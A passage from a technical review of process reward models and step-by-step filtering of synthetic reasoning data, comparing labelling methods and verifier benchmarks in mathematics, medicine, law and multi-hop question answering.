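| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The human labels cover different problems, so only the first two rows are directly comparable. Still, the three PRMs rank in the opposite order on ProcessBench from their order in best-of-8, where all three did slightly worse than majority voting, which scored 66.2%. A PRM can do well at picking right answers while failing to flag wrong steps. Zhang and colleagues also looked at the ProcessBench solutions that have right answers but wrong steps. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found the error in 3.8% of them on average, compared with 38.2% for the same base model trained on human labels.

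The best way to combine step scores also depends on where the labels came from. A rollout score already predicts how the whole solution will turn out, so multiplying the scores counts the same doubt repeatedly. PRMs trained on rollout labels worked better using only the last step's score, while those trained on labels from people or an LLM judge worked better using the minimum or product of the step scores.

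To remedy this, Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if rollouts and an LLM judge agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the data remained, and a PRM trained on it did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. Applied to prose, this filter would discard the Shelley chain if the judge flagged the false date but the rollouts didn't reveal it. The PRM would then lose an example of exactly the error that answer-only filtering misses.

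### VersaPRM: labels in fourteen fields

*VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended PRM training beyond mathematics. Its questions come from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 categories, including law, philosophy, health and history. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, wrote 16 chains for each of 5,750 questions. A larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, then read each chain and picked out the first bad step, if any.

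The labelling instructions count a step as bad if it is false, hard to verify, off topic or a dead end. "She was English" could therefore count as bad in the second Shelley chain, although it would pass under REVEAL's rules as true but irrelevant. The labeller found a bad step in 56% of the 84,098 chains left after removing overlong and unreadable ones.

The labeller also had the correct answer. Zeng and colleagues checked 90 chains by hand and agreed with 83% of the verdicts that a chain was sound and 70% of the verdicts that it was flawed. From this they estimate that about 75% of the chains have correct labels. They then withheld both the correct answer and the definitions of good and bad steps from the labeller. On the chains it had originally judged sound, agreement fell from 83% to 7%, presumably because it now judged nearly every chain flawed. Because they withheld both at once, the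 test doesn't show how much the answer itself helped.

Knowing the answer can also mislead a labeller. According to Rahman and colleagues, the labeller then tends to pass flawed steps when the chain's answer is right and reject sound steps when the answer is wrong. They studied mathematics, but the risk seems at least as great for reasoning in prose.

Zeng and colleagues built VersaPRM by taking a PRM trained on the mathematics labels in PRM800K and training it further on their new data. They tested it on separate MMLU-Pro questions, up to 150 per field, using majority voting over 16 chains, with each chain's vote weighted by its lowest step score. The table compares VersaPRM's results with the best result in each field from five PRMs trained only on mathematics.

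| Field | Majority voting | Best mathematics-only PRM | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4% | 67.2% | 68.9% |
| Law | 35.9% | 37.2% | 43.9% |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | 45.3% | 49.1% |
| Biology | 75.4% | 76.4% | 80.0% |
| Psychology | 61.6% | 62.3% | 64.5% |
| Health | 63.4% | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| History | 49.2% | 49.9% | 50.7% |

The mathematics-only PRMs barely beat majority voting outside science and mathematics. (The abstract of *VersaPRM* reports a 1.3-point gain in law for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, but the detailed results show that gain for Math-Shepherd's PRM and only 0.35 points for Qwen's.) VersaPRM beat majority voting in every field. Its gain in law was 7.9 points, or about 11 of the 145 questions. In health and history, it beat the best mathematics-only PRM by only one or two questions.

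Some of the advantage could come from practice with MMLU-Pro's format. Zeng and colleagues tested this by training one PRM on only the mathematics part of their data and another on a random sample of the same size from all fields. The PRM trained on the mixed sample did better, and was slightly better even in mathematics, so varied training data does seem to help.

These results measure final answers, so they don't show that VersaPRM finds bad steps in legal or medical reasoning. The 70B labeller had the answers and probably had more legal knowledge than the 8B model that wrote the chains, and VersaPRM may have learned partly to recognise plausible answers. A later controlled comparison, which the next section covers, casts doubt on its advantage.

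The method needs an answer key and a labeller that knows the subject well enough to explain where a chain of reasoning went wrong. Exam questions have answer keys, but legal memos and treatment plans usually don't.

### Labels from a logic engine

A solver can label inferences without an answer key. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this method to build FoVer, a training set with two parts, in *Training Step-Level Reasoning Verifiers with Formal Verification Tools*. In the first part, a model solves logic puzzles written entirely in symbols, and Z3 checks whether each conclusion follows from its premises. In the second, a model solves school mathematics problems in prose, a larger model translates the solutions for the theorem prover Isabelle, and Isabelle checks each step on the assumption that the others are correct.

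FoVer avoids the translation errors described in the third section because it trains the PRM on the formal text itself, so the labels always match the PRM's input. However, the training data contains no ordinary prose. Kamoi and colleagues hypothesize that learning to check formal steps carries over to checking steps in general.

They tested this idea by choosing the best of five chains on 12 benchmarks. With Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy rose to 58.8%, from 55.9% when the same model was used as a PRM without this training. With Qwen 2.5 7B, it rose from 61.6% to 63.3%. For Llama, the gains were large on tasks that supply all the facts and ask what follows from them. On HANS, which asks whether one sentence implies another, accuracy rose from 73.6% to 82.8%.

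On MMLU-Pro questions without mathematics, which depend much more on outside knowledge, the gains were 0.8 and 2.0 points. With samples of up to 250 questions, neither was statistically significant, and a Llama PRM trained on mathematics rollouts did just as well as FoVer's. Some individual cases are encouraging. In a philosophy question, a chain included the inference that absolutists, who hold that murder is always wrong, must also hold that one should never prevent murder. The PRM's score for this step fell from 0.99 before training to 0.47 after.

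The method needs only rules of inference, so it teaches a PRM no facts about the world. A PRM trained this way might learn to reject the second Shelley chain, but the training data could not help it reject 1822.

### Planting the error

Another way to get labels is to insert errors into correct steps, so that their locations are known. *VersaPRM* did this with a language model, producing 73,829 rewritten steps, but adding them to its training data gave no significant improvement. A model asked to insert an error in prose may write a step that is still correct, or one that no longer fits the steps after it.

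Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, plant the errors in symbolic logic instead:

1. A program builds a chain of deductions, and a prover confirms every step.
2. The program replaces one step with an error that suits the rule in use, such as reading "either A or B, but not both" as "A or B, or both".
3. The prover works out the later steps again as if the false conclusion were true.
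4. For most types of error, the prover confirms that the false conclusion doesn't follow from the earlier steps.
5. A language model translates the correct and the flawed chain into prose, using the same names and background story for both.

This produces two fluent chains that differ from a known step onwards. The flawed chain stays consistent with its mistake, so it resembles the strong-model errors described in the previous section.

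Some of the flawed chains reach the right conclusion. One pair concerns a baker called Monkey Buns. The rules imply that he either enjoys baking and makes animal-shaped pastries, or does neither. The correct chain establishes that he makes the pastries and then concludes that he enjoys baking, while the flawed chain draws the same conclusion without mentioning the pastries. Both end with the correct conclusion that he never took over the family bakery. Answer-only filtering would keep the flawed chain, and rollouts might well pass its faulty step.

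However, it is debatable whether that step is wrong. The given facts imply that he makes the pastries, so the flawed chain omits a link but does not draw a false conclusion. The step should pass under the REVEAL rules, which require a step to follow from the question and the earlier steps. About a fifth of the 20,000 training errors are structural flaws like this one, and some only repeat an earlier step. The position of each planted flaw is certain, but people may disagree about whether it is an error.

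A PRM trained on these pairs raised average best-of-8 accuracy on seven reasoning benchmarks from 52.8% to 59.1% with Llama-3.1-8B and from 56.7% to 61.5% with Qwen-2.5-7B. On MMLU-Pro questions without mathematics, accuracy rose by 8.6 and 4.9 points, respectively. These gains are larger than FoVer's, although the two projects used different samples.

The comparison with majority voting is less clear. With Llama, Chi and Wang report an average of 57.4% for majority voting, below their PRM's 59.1%, but the seven majority-voting scores they list average 60.9%. They also list a perfect selector as scoring lower than majority voting on the same task, which is impossible. With Qwen, the figures are consistent, and the PRM beats majority voting by 7.5 points.

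The method assumes that the original chain is correct, which is easy to guarantee in an invented world with explicit rules. A developer who wanted to plant the error "She died in 1822" in a real biography would first need a chain with the true date. That may be practical for history questions, but legal and clinical arguments seldom reduce to explicit rules. The most frequent planted errors are also confusions between "and", "or" and "either/or", while lawyers and doctors presumably make more varied mistakes.

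### Comparing steps with a written solution

Some datasets include a worked solution as well as an answer. *SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych) uses the worked solution to label the steps in a chain of reasoning. In a single pass, a language model goes through the chain, finds the parts of the question and the worked solution relevant to each step, explains whether the step is right, and labels it. One step may correspond to several in the worked solution, or several to one, because two solutions rarely divide an argument in the same way.

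If the worked solution states that Mary Shelley died in 1851, the labeller can see that 1822 is wrong without remembering her biography. Of the methods that don't use human labellers, providing a worked solution makes the false date easiest to catch. It also has the most demanding data requirement, because someone must already have written out correct reasoning for every training question. Rizvi and colleagues used clean worked solutions and left noisy ones to future work.

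On mathematics, SPARE's labels were about as accurate as rollout labels and took less than half as many tokens to produce. Both methods agreed with people on roughly 87% of steps in school problems and 76% in competition problems. Among competition steps that matched a single reference step, SPARE caught 70% of the wrong ones and passed 84% of the right ones, while rollouts caught 85% and passed 67%. Rollouts were stricter here, probably because the small model often failed to finish a hard problem even from a sound step. On short-answer prose questions, rollouts would tend to be too lenient instead.

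One test used MuSiQue, a set of questions that, like the Shelley question, need facts from several passages. Choosing among 20 chains, a PRM trained on SPARE's labels reached 34.9% accuracy, the best method using an outcome reward model (ORM) reached 34.8%, and majority voting reached 19.7%. A trained verifier therefore helped a great deal, but training it on steps rather than answers made almost no difference. On spatial puzzles in prose, the step labels gave a clearer gain, from 41.7% to 43.7%.

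### Voting on labels without a reference

When there is no answer key or worked solution, a model can label the steps by checking the same chain repeatedly and taking the majority verdict on each step. Rahman and colleagues did this with Qwen3-32B, which checked each mathematics solution 16 times. When the researchers checked 788 steps by hand, the majority verdicts matched theirs 89% of the time, compared with 76% for a single check.

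A PRM trained on labels from a single check scored 63.9 on ProcessBench, or 66.4 if the labeller saw the correct answer. Training on the voted labels gave 67.5. Voting removes careless mistakes as long as the labeller is right more often than wrong about each step. Like CRAFT in the previous section, it can't remove a mistake that the labeller repeats in every check. Such mistakes are probably less common in mathematics, where the labeller can redo the calculation, than in law or medicine.

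### Verifiers that write out their check

Most of the PRMs above return only a number. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, train one called ThinkPRM that writes out its reasoning about each step before giving a verdict.

For training examples, they had the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview check solutions from PRM800K. They kept a written check only if its verdict on every step matched the human label and it wasn't too long. A 14-billion-parameter verifier trained on a thousand of these checks, covering about 8,000 step labels, did better on ProcessBench than an ordinary PRM trained from the same base model on all 712,000 labels. The base model already had considerable ability to check mathematics, and the training mainly made it reliable. Without training, the models often got stuck in loops or started solving the problem themselves.

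Khalifa and colleagues also tried a simpler filter, which kept a check if its final verdict matched whether the solution's answer was right, regardless of what it had concluded about the other steps. This produced 128,000 examples instead of 65,000, but a substantially worse verifier. The problem with answer-only filtering also affects the verifier's training data.

ThinkPRM was trained only on mathematics, but it generalized to other subjects better than the ordinary PRM. It scored 8 points higher on 86 graduate-level physics questions, a difference of about seven questions, and 4.5 points higher on programming problems. Neither test resembles legal or medical prose. ThinkPRM's written checks also take more computation to produce, and after marking one step wrong, the verifier becomes more likely to reject later steps.

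ThinkPRM needs few labels, which may matter more for prose than the physics results do. It still needs people who can recognise a correct step, but specialists could plausibly label a thousand legal or clinical chains, whereas most projects could not label 800,000 steps. The specialists would first have to agree on the labels, and the base model would need to know enough law or medicine to write checks that match them.

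## How reliable are step verifiers outside mathematics?

Testing a verifier requires comparing its verdicts with those of people who know the subject. The comparison should measure both the share of wrong steps the verifier catches and the share of right steps it accepts, because a verifier that rejects every step catches all the errors but is useless. Benchmarks for general-knowledge questions and medicine measure both shares reasonably well. There is much less evidence for law, and many results for other fields measure only how often a verifier picks the right final answer.

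### General-knowledge questions

REVEAL, the 2024 benchmark used in the three tests in the first section, contains labels that Jacovi and colleagues collected for 3,360 steps in 1,002 reasoning chains. Three language models of the time wrote the chains, answering questions that ranged from sports trivia to rough estimates, such as how much water a school uses in a week.

Verifiers did better on facts than on logic. An 11-billion-parameter model trained to judge whether one text implies another reached a macro-F1 of 88 on whether a Wikipedia paragraph supported a step, but only 47 on whether a step followed from the earlier ones. The best prompted model, PaLM 2, scored 78 on the logic task. Of the reasoning chains, 77% had a step without full support and only 19% had an invalid inference, so the verifiers were better at judging the more common kind of error, provided that the search had found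 the right paragraph.

Judging each step and combining the verdicts worked better than asking once about the whole chain. PaLM 2's score rose from 62 to 76, and GPT-3's from 36 to 72. Most of the gain came from recognising flawed chains, which made up about 80% of the set. All the models remained poor at recognising sound chains, with F1 scores between 30 and 56. That would be a serious weakness in a filter for training data, where most chains with right answers may be sound.

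### Planted errors in medicine

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) cover medicine on a much larger scale in *MedPRMBench*, which has 6,500 test questions and 113,910 labelled steps. They started with correct reasoning chains, more than half written by experts, and used language models to insert 14 kinds of error, including altered numbers, skipped safety checks and incomplete lists of possible diagnoses. One altered chain contains a made-up blood-test result that later steps rely on, yet the final diagnosis is still correct.

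Eighty-six physicians reviewed the labels. On a sample of 1,000 questions with a second, independent annotation, the physicians agreed on 84.7% of steps (kappa = 0.69). However, a physician's correction counted only if at least two of three language models supported it, and Zheng and colleagues dropped 1,600 of about 15,000 candidates that lacked this support. The benchmark therefore leaves out many of the cases where physicians and models disagree, which probably makes it easier for models.

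The main measure, PRMScore, averages the F1 scores for wrong steps and right steps. The table shows why a single score is not enough. Both step columns come from the chains with planted errors.

| Verifier | Wrong steps caught | Right steps accepted | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 79.0% | 74.3% | 75.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompted | 82.5% | 69.1% | 73.7 |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | 85.7% | 15.9% | 39.0 |
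| Meditron3-8B, prompted | 9.7% | 96.4% | 46.8 |
| Med-PRM-Reward, an earlier medical PRM | 83.8% | 39.9% | 56.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on this benchmark's training set | 75.7% | 95.2% | 86.6 |

QwQ-32B caught the most errors here because it rejected nearly every step. GPT-5.4 had the best score of the 20 prompted models, but it rejected a quarter of the correct steps. Newer models may well do better.

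The trained PRM looks much stronger, but the same procedure planted the errors in its training and test data. It caught 97.5% of the steps with altered numbers, 69% of those with a missed safety check and only 53% of those with a missing prerequisite. This fits the finding in the fourth section that omissions are the hardest errors to notice.

Expert review of the training labels raised the share of wrong steps that the process reward model (PRM) caught from 70% to 77%, averaged over three training runs, and reduced the share of error-free chains with a false alarm from 5.6% to 2.1%. Of the mathematics PRMs that Zheng and colleagues could run reliably, the best caught only 32% of the wrong medical steps.

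Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones, because an edit can fit poorly with the surrounding text. Zheng and colleagues list this difference as a limitation. They also tested models on 700 chains whose planted errors were mild and left the answer unchanged, like the flawed chains that pass answer-only filtering. Eight of the nine leading commercial and open models scored lower on these chains, and the average drop across all nine was 1.5 points.

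### Giving the judge an expert's reasoning

A judge can do much better with an expert's reasoning to compare against. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 difficult medical questions for which experts wrote out the reasoning step by step. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, goes through the expert steps one at a time and checks whether the evaluated model's reasoning adequately supports each one. The reasoning's score is the share of expert steps it supports.

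Averaged over chains from 12 models, the judge's decisions matched those of medical experts with an F1 of 0.843. Its chain scores correlated with the experts' at 0.68 to 0.87, depending on the model. When the judge had the question and answer but no expert reasoning, the correlation was only 0.01 to 0.27, and its scores were much too high, averaging 0.82 to 0.91 where the experts' averaged 0.45 to 0.76.

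The judge checks whether the expert's steps appear in the chain, not whether each of the model's own steps is right, so its F1 of 0.843 does not measure how well it finds wrong steps. A chain that covers all the expert's points and adds a false one could still get full marks. In one case, the judge mistakenly gave credit for reasoning that the model later rejected.

Running the method on the benchmark takes about 52 minutes and costs about $0.80, compared with about 62 hours of expert time. But someone must first write expert reasoning for every question. A developer who had such reasoning for a whole training set might prefer to train on it directly.

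### Law and everyday reasoning

Recent legal benchmarks mostly cover units larger than steps. In *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a reward model has to choose the better of two whole answers. Five master's students in law spent 560 hours checking the preferred answers, so even these coarser labels take a lot of work. For writing tasks, the students also saw the automatic scorer's reasoning, which may have swayed them. In *AR-BENCH* (2026), models have to detect, classify and correct errors in court judgments. They did best at detection and much worse at correction, which is mildly encouraging for filtering, since a filter only has to detect errors.

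Raina and colleagues come closest to testing step judges in law, using European human rights cases. Three LLM judges rated how comprehensively GPT-5.4 had covered each step of the legal analysis. Their ratings correlated only weakly with those of the law students, from 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 0.33 for GPT-5.5. Agreement among the students was only 0.09 after correction for chance, although 87% of their ratings were within a point of each other. The ratings varied so little that these correlations are weak evidence of whether the judges were good.

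Labelling everyday reasoning is difficult too. For *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026), pairs of annotators read models' reasoning chains for logic problems to work out how the models had reached their answers. Agreement was better for the chains of reasoning models, but even there kappa was only 0.48.

Finding the first error is harder than classifying individual steps, even where the labels are certain. On 100 of Chi and Wang's synthetic logic chains, Gemini 3.1 classified 94% of steps correctly but found the first unsupported step in 82.5% of chains. For GPT-4o, the figures were 48% and 16%.

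Results are worse on the multi-field exam questions used for *VersaPRM*. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), a PRM trained on all the step labels for those questions reached an F1 of only 49.5 at finding the first error. Part of the problem must be the many mislabelled chains in that data. With labels this noisy, knowing the position of the error added little, since a second verifier trained only on whether each chain contained a wrong step still reached 46.0.

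### Four verifiers in fourteen fields

In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct comparison of PRMs and ORMs outside mathematics. They trained each as a discriminative verifier, which outputs a score directly, and as a generative one, which first writes out a check, as ThinkPRM does.

Despite its name, the generative ORM also works through the steps. It is prompted to verify the solution "step by step" and then say whether the answer is correct. Unlike the generative PRM, it gives one verdict for the whole chain instead of one per step, and it is trained on answer labels. The comparison is therefore mainly between two kinds of training and scoring, and an ORM that wins may still do so because it reads the steps.

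In mathematics, the results matched earlier work. The discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM, and the generative verifiers beat both, with the generative ORM slightly ahead.

For the other fields, Lee and colleagues used the *VersaPRM* data, in which every question has ten answer options. Five models generated 16 chains per question, and each verifier chose one. The table shows the share of correct answers when all four verifiers started from the same 14-billion-parameter model.

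| Model that wrote the chains | Majority voting | Discriminative ORM | Discriminative PRM | Generative ORM | Generative PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4% | 61.1% | 60.3% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 70.1% | 67.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5% | 64.9% | 64.9% | 70.0% | 64.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0% | 61.9% | 61.3% | 64.6% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 76.0% | 73.8% |

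The two discriminative verifiers are practically tied, so step labels gave no advantage. The generative ORM beats the next best verifier by 2 to 5 points in every row. On separate medical and legal exams, it beat the generative PRM on chains from SmolLM3 and roughly matched it on chains from Gemma. Both generative verifiers scored well above the discriminative ones on these exams.

Generative verifiers take more computation because they write out their checks. At the speeds Lee and colleagues measured, scoring 100,000 chains would take about 50 seconds with a discriminative verifier and 95 minutes with the generative ORM. Either is fast enough for a training set.

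### Do long chains explain the result?

Lee and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for the PRMs' weakness. Suppose a PRM multiplies its step scores to get a chain score. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the errors in the individual scores add up too. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the logarithm of the PRM's chain score and the logarithm of the true probability that the chain is right. For a chain of $T$ steps, they prove that

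$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2] \ge (\sigma^2 - 2k\rho)\,T.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is a lower bound on the average variance of the step errors. Errors can cancel only between steps at most $k$ apart, and $\rho$ limits how much they cancel. If $\sigma^2 > 2k\rho$, the expected squared error grows at least linearly with the length of the chain. A generative PRM adds variance at each step because it samples its written check. The corresponding bound for ORMs doesn't depend on length.

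The theorem is correct, but its conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions. The proof assumes that the variance of the ORM's error doesn't depend on chain length, so the ORM's bound doesn't either, although long chains could well be harder for an ORM too. It also assumes that a right final answer means every earlier step is right, which rules out false positives. The theorem covers multiplied step scores, while the discriminative PRM in the main experiments uses the lowest step score.

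If a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps, and its mistakes are independent, it accepts every step of a sound $T$-step chain with probability $0.95^T$. That is 77% for five steps and 36% for twenty.

A verifier's mistakes on different steps can be far from independent. The trained medical PRM in *MedPRMBench* rejected 4.8% of the correct steps in chains with planted errors. If these mistakes were independent and equally common in error-free chains, which average 8.4 steps, about a third of those chains would have had a false alarm, but only 2.0% did. The false alarms evidently cluster in chains that contain a real error, perhaps on correct steps that follow a wrong one. They do no harm there when the whole chain should be rejected anyway.

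The evidence on chain length from the 14 fields is also mixed. Both PRMs lost accuracy relative to the ORMs as chains grew longer. But across fields, Lee and colleagues found that the correlation between average chain length and the gain over majority voting was −0.61 for the generative PRM and only −0.06 for the discriminative one. Length may therefore explain why generative PRMs struggled, but it explains little about why discriminative PRMs lost their lead.

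### Noisy labels and missing long chains

Label noise is a more likely explanation for the discriminative PRM's results. Lee and colleagues randomly flipped step labels in the human-labelled mathematics data and retrained the verifiers. The discriminative PRM got much worse, but the generative PRM did not. This test probably understates the risk in law or medicine, where a labelling model repeats the same factual errors, which don't average out as random flips do.

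Better labels helped somewhat. After Gemini 2.0 Flash replaced about 60% of the step labels in the multi-field data, the discriminative PRM's accuracy on chains from Llama-3.1-8B rose from 65.6% to 66.6%. The discriminative ORM scored 65.4%.

The generative PRM has a different problem, which comes from how its training examples are filtered. As with ThinkPRM, a larger model writes the checks, and only those that match the labels are kept. A check for the ORM needs only one matching verdict, while a check for the PRM needs every verdict to match up to the first wrong step, which happens less often in long chains.

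Filtering kept 51% of the checks for the ORM and 28% for the PRM, so the PRM learned from fewer and shorter examples. Before filtering, chain lengths in the training data differed from those in the test data by an average of 0.2 steps. After filtering, the difference was 0.5 steps for the ORM and 3.1 for the PRM. The PRM tended to do worst in the fields where the difference grew most.

However, most of that shift came from calculation-heavy subjects. The gap was 12.7 steps in engineering and 6.9 in chemistry, but only 1.3 in law, 1.0 in health and 0.6 in history. Lee and colleagues also tried a looser filter. For flawed chains, it required only that the check and the labels agree that some step was wrong. This kept 45% of the checks and cut the overall gap to 2.0 steps, but accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 64.8%, still below the generative ORM's 70.0%. Missing long chains can't be the whole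 explanation, and in prose they are probably a small part of it.

### When a verifier rejects a right answer

All of these scores have a drawback for filtering training data. Lee and colleagues count a verifier as correct if it accepts a chain with a right answer or rejects one with a wrong answer. They therefore mark a PRM wrong when it correctly rejects the first Shelley chain for its false date.

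Chains with a wrong step and a right answer are common. Rahman and colleagues describe ProcessBench as containing 3,400 mathematics solutions from 12 models, with expert labels. Lee and colleagues found a wrong step and a right answer in 15.3% of the cases. A perfect step verifier that rejected every chain with a wrong step would therefore score at most 84.7% on this test. PRMs did especially badly on these chains, and the larger PRMs did worse than the smaller ones. Lee and colleagues interpret this as a failure to notice that the chain had recovered from its mistake, but it could equally mean that the larger PRMs were better at finding wrong steps. Zhang and colleagues, whose study the previous section discussed, counted finding the error in such a solution as a success.

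The scoring is odder still because it conflicts with the ORMs' training. For the mathematics experiments, Lee and colleagues labelled a chain as right only if all its steps were right. The test therefore rewarded an ORM for accepting these chains, even though each had at least one wrong step and would have been labelled wrong in training.

By the definition in the first section, all 15.3% are false positives, but they include both chains that correct an error and chains that rely on it. A chain might give 1822 as the year Mary Shelley died, then correct it to 1851 because 1822 was the year her husband died. A reader would probably accept that argument. The first Shelley chain never corrects the date and uses it to reach the conclusion. Lee and colleagues don't report how many of the chains fall into each group.

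Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, have a way to separate them. They link every step to the earlier steps it relies on, and then trace whether each wrong step feeds into an answer. In chains from three reasoning models, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science, they found that:

- 79.6% of wrong steps fed into no answer, often because the model abandoned that line of thought;
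- 14.4% led to a wrong answer;
- 6.0% led to a right answer, like the false date in the Shelley chain.

In long chains that check themselves, abandoned errors far outnumber errors that support a right answer. The exact split is uncertain because language models found the links and judged the steps, and an error looks unused whenever the models miss a link. The percentages also count steps from all chains, including those with wrong answers, so they can't be applied directly to the 15.3%. ProcessBench dates from 2024, before most models wrote long self-correcting chains, so its share of real recoveries is probably lower than these figures suggest.

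A legal training example in Lee, Lee and colleagues' paper shows how an ORM can learn to overlook a wrong step. The question is whether a shopper must warn a stranger about a falling display case. The chain reaches the right answer, that she has no such duty, but includes the false claim that "Good Samaritan" laws protect people from liability for *failing* to help, when they protect people who do help. The written check describes the law correctly but doesn't mention the chain's error, and it approves the solution. Because the answer is right, the check goes into the ORM's training data.

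None of this invalidates the best-of-16 results. A verifier can reject flawed chains and still choose the right answer if some sound chains reach it. But the results concern choosing answers, so they don't show that the generative ORM would be the best filter for reasoning.

Zheng and colleagues used their medical PRM to choose answers to two sets of medical exam questions. Three models each wrote 64 chains per question, and the PRM scored each chain by its lowest step score. Weighting votes by these scores beat plain majority voting in all six combinations of model and question set, but only by 0.2 to 1.1 points, and only one gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Choosing the highest-scoring chain was worse than majority voting in five of the six combinations, by up to 5.7 points.

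With 64 chains, majority voting already removes many accidental errors, which left less room for improvement. The poor results for single chains are more worrying. They could mean that the PRM gave higher scores to chains that looked sound but had wrong answers, or that it was less accurate on natural errors than on planted ones. Distinguishing these explanations would require expert labels on the chains themselves.

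### What a filter would leave behind

Someone building a training set needs to know what remains after filtering. Take the illustrative pool from the second section in which 26% of the chains are false positives, and suppose that a verifier passes 80% of sound chains and 30% of flawed ones. Out of 100 chains, it keeps 59.2 sound ones and 7.8 flawed ones. The share of false positives falls to

$$\frac{7.8}{59.2 + 7.8} \approx 12\%,$$

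and the developer loses a third of the data. Nearly half of the discarded chains were sound.

Chain length affects this result. Suppose that each flawed chain has one wrong step, and that the verifier judges each step independently, catching the wrong step 75% of the time and rejecting 5% of correct steps. The trained medical PRM achieved similar rates on chains with planted errors.

| Steps per chain | Sound chains kept | Flawed chains kept | Whole pool kept | False positives among kept chains |
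|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 20% | 63% | 8% |
| 10 | 60% | 16% | 48% | 8% |
| 20 | 36% | 9% | 29% | 8% |

False alarms remove sound and flawed chains at almost the same rate, so longer chains leave the developer with less data but don't make that data less clean. In practice, though, longer chains probably contain more errors to begin with. Filtering a pool of mixed lengths would also remove most of the long chains, so the model would learn mainly from short arguments.

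The *MedPRMBench* results are much better than those in this calculation. The trained PRM passed 98% of error-free chains and flagged the first wrong step in 92% of the others. At those rates, the same pool would end up with less than 3% false positives and lose hardly any sound chains. But the altered chains in that benchmark have more than three wrong steps on average, so the verifier has several chances to reject them, while it would have only one chance to reject a natural chain with a single false date.

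## Do models learn better from synthetic data filtered step by step?

Filtering training data step by step is useful only if the model trained on it improves. Researchers can test this by training copies of one model on differently filtered data and comparing them on new questions. But besides removing wrong steps, a step filter shrinks the dataset and may favour easy questions or short chains of reasoning, so a gain in accuracy can have several causes.

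### Four filters for multi-hop questions

*Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2025) describes the most useful experiment for prose tasks, which uses a method called Step-Wise Reinforcement Learning (SWiRL). The team had the open model Gemma 2 27B answer 10,000 HotPotQA questions five times each with a search tool. Each question needs facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs. In the resulting 50,000 chains, each step is a piece of reasoning that ends in either a search query or the final answer. For the Shelley question, the model might search for the author of *Frankenstein*, then her date of death, then the opening of the tower, and then answer.

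A second model, Gemini 1.5 Pro Thinking, read each step together with everything before it and decided whether the step was reasonable. It had no reference answers. Goldie and colleagues then compared four training sets with the same number of chains:

- chains chosen without any filter;
- chains in which the judge accepted every step, whatever the final answer;
- chains with the right final answer, whatever the steps;
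- chains that passed both tests.

SWiRL doesn't train the model to copy these chains. It cuts a chain with $k$ steps into $k$ pieces, each of which stops just before a step. The model writes its own next step from that point, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scores it. Training maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim T,\; a \sim \pi_\theta(s)}\,[R(a \mid s)],$$

where $s$ is a piece of a stored chain, $T$ is the set of all such pieces, $a$ is the model's new step and $R$ is the score.

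Filtering by steps alone gave the highest accuracy on every test set. On every test set except MuSiQue, both training sets that used an answer filter gave lower accuracy than the unfiltered one.

Goldie and colleagues suggest that the model benefits from seeing both good and bad examples. A simpler explanation, based on the formula, is that the last piece of a chain stops before the final answer, so the model never trains on a wrong final answer. Difficulty may also matter. If the model answers one question correctly in all five attempts and another in only one, the answer filter keeps five chains for the first and one for the second. In a training set of fixed size, easy questions then crowd out hard ones.

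The next table shows accuracy before and after SWiRL training, on samples of 300 questions. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and the other four test sets contain multi-hop questions.

| Test set | Untrained | Trained on HotPotQA chains | Trained on GSM8K chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 65% | 73% | 71% |
| MuSiQue | 45% | 50% | 49% |
| CofCA | 54% | 62% | 56% |
| BeerQA | 59% | 68% | 68% |
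| GSM8K | 65% | 76% | 79% |

A larger test, with 900 to 1,500 questions per set, found gains of 6.5 to 8.0 points, with margins of error of about 2 to 3 points. The improvement is therefore real, but filtering accounts for only part of it, because training on unfiltered chains also beat the untrained model. Training on mathematics with a calculator helped on HotPotQA almost as much as training on HotPotQA itself, so much of the benefit probably comes from general habits, such as splitting up a question and using tools at the right time.

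The share of steps that the judge rated as sound rose from 82.5% to 91.0% on HotPotQA and from 87.5% to 91.6% on GSM8K. But the same judge, with the same prompt, had filtered the training data, and a closely related model had supplied the rewards, so this share should rise even if the model has partly learned to write steps that this judge rates as sound. Other models graded the final answers against reference answers, so fitting the judge's ratings can't explain the whole improvement, but correct answers are weak evidence that the steps are sound.

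"Reasonable" is also a weaker standard than "true". Searching for Mary Shelley's date of death is a reasonable step, and the model then gets the date from the search result. A model that has to recall the date has many more chances to get it wrong, so the finding applies best to tasks in which documents provide the facts.

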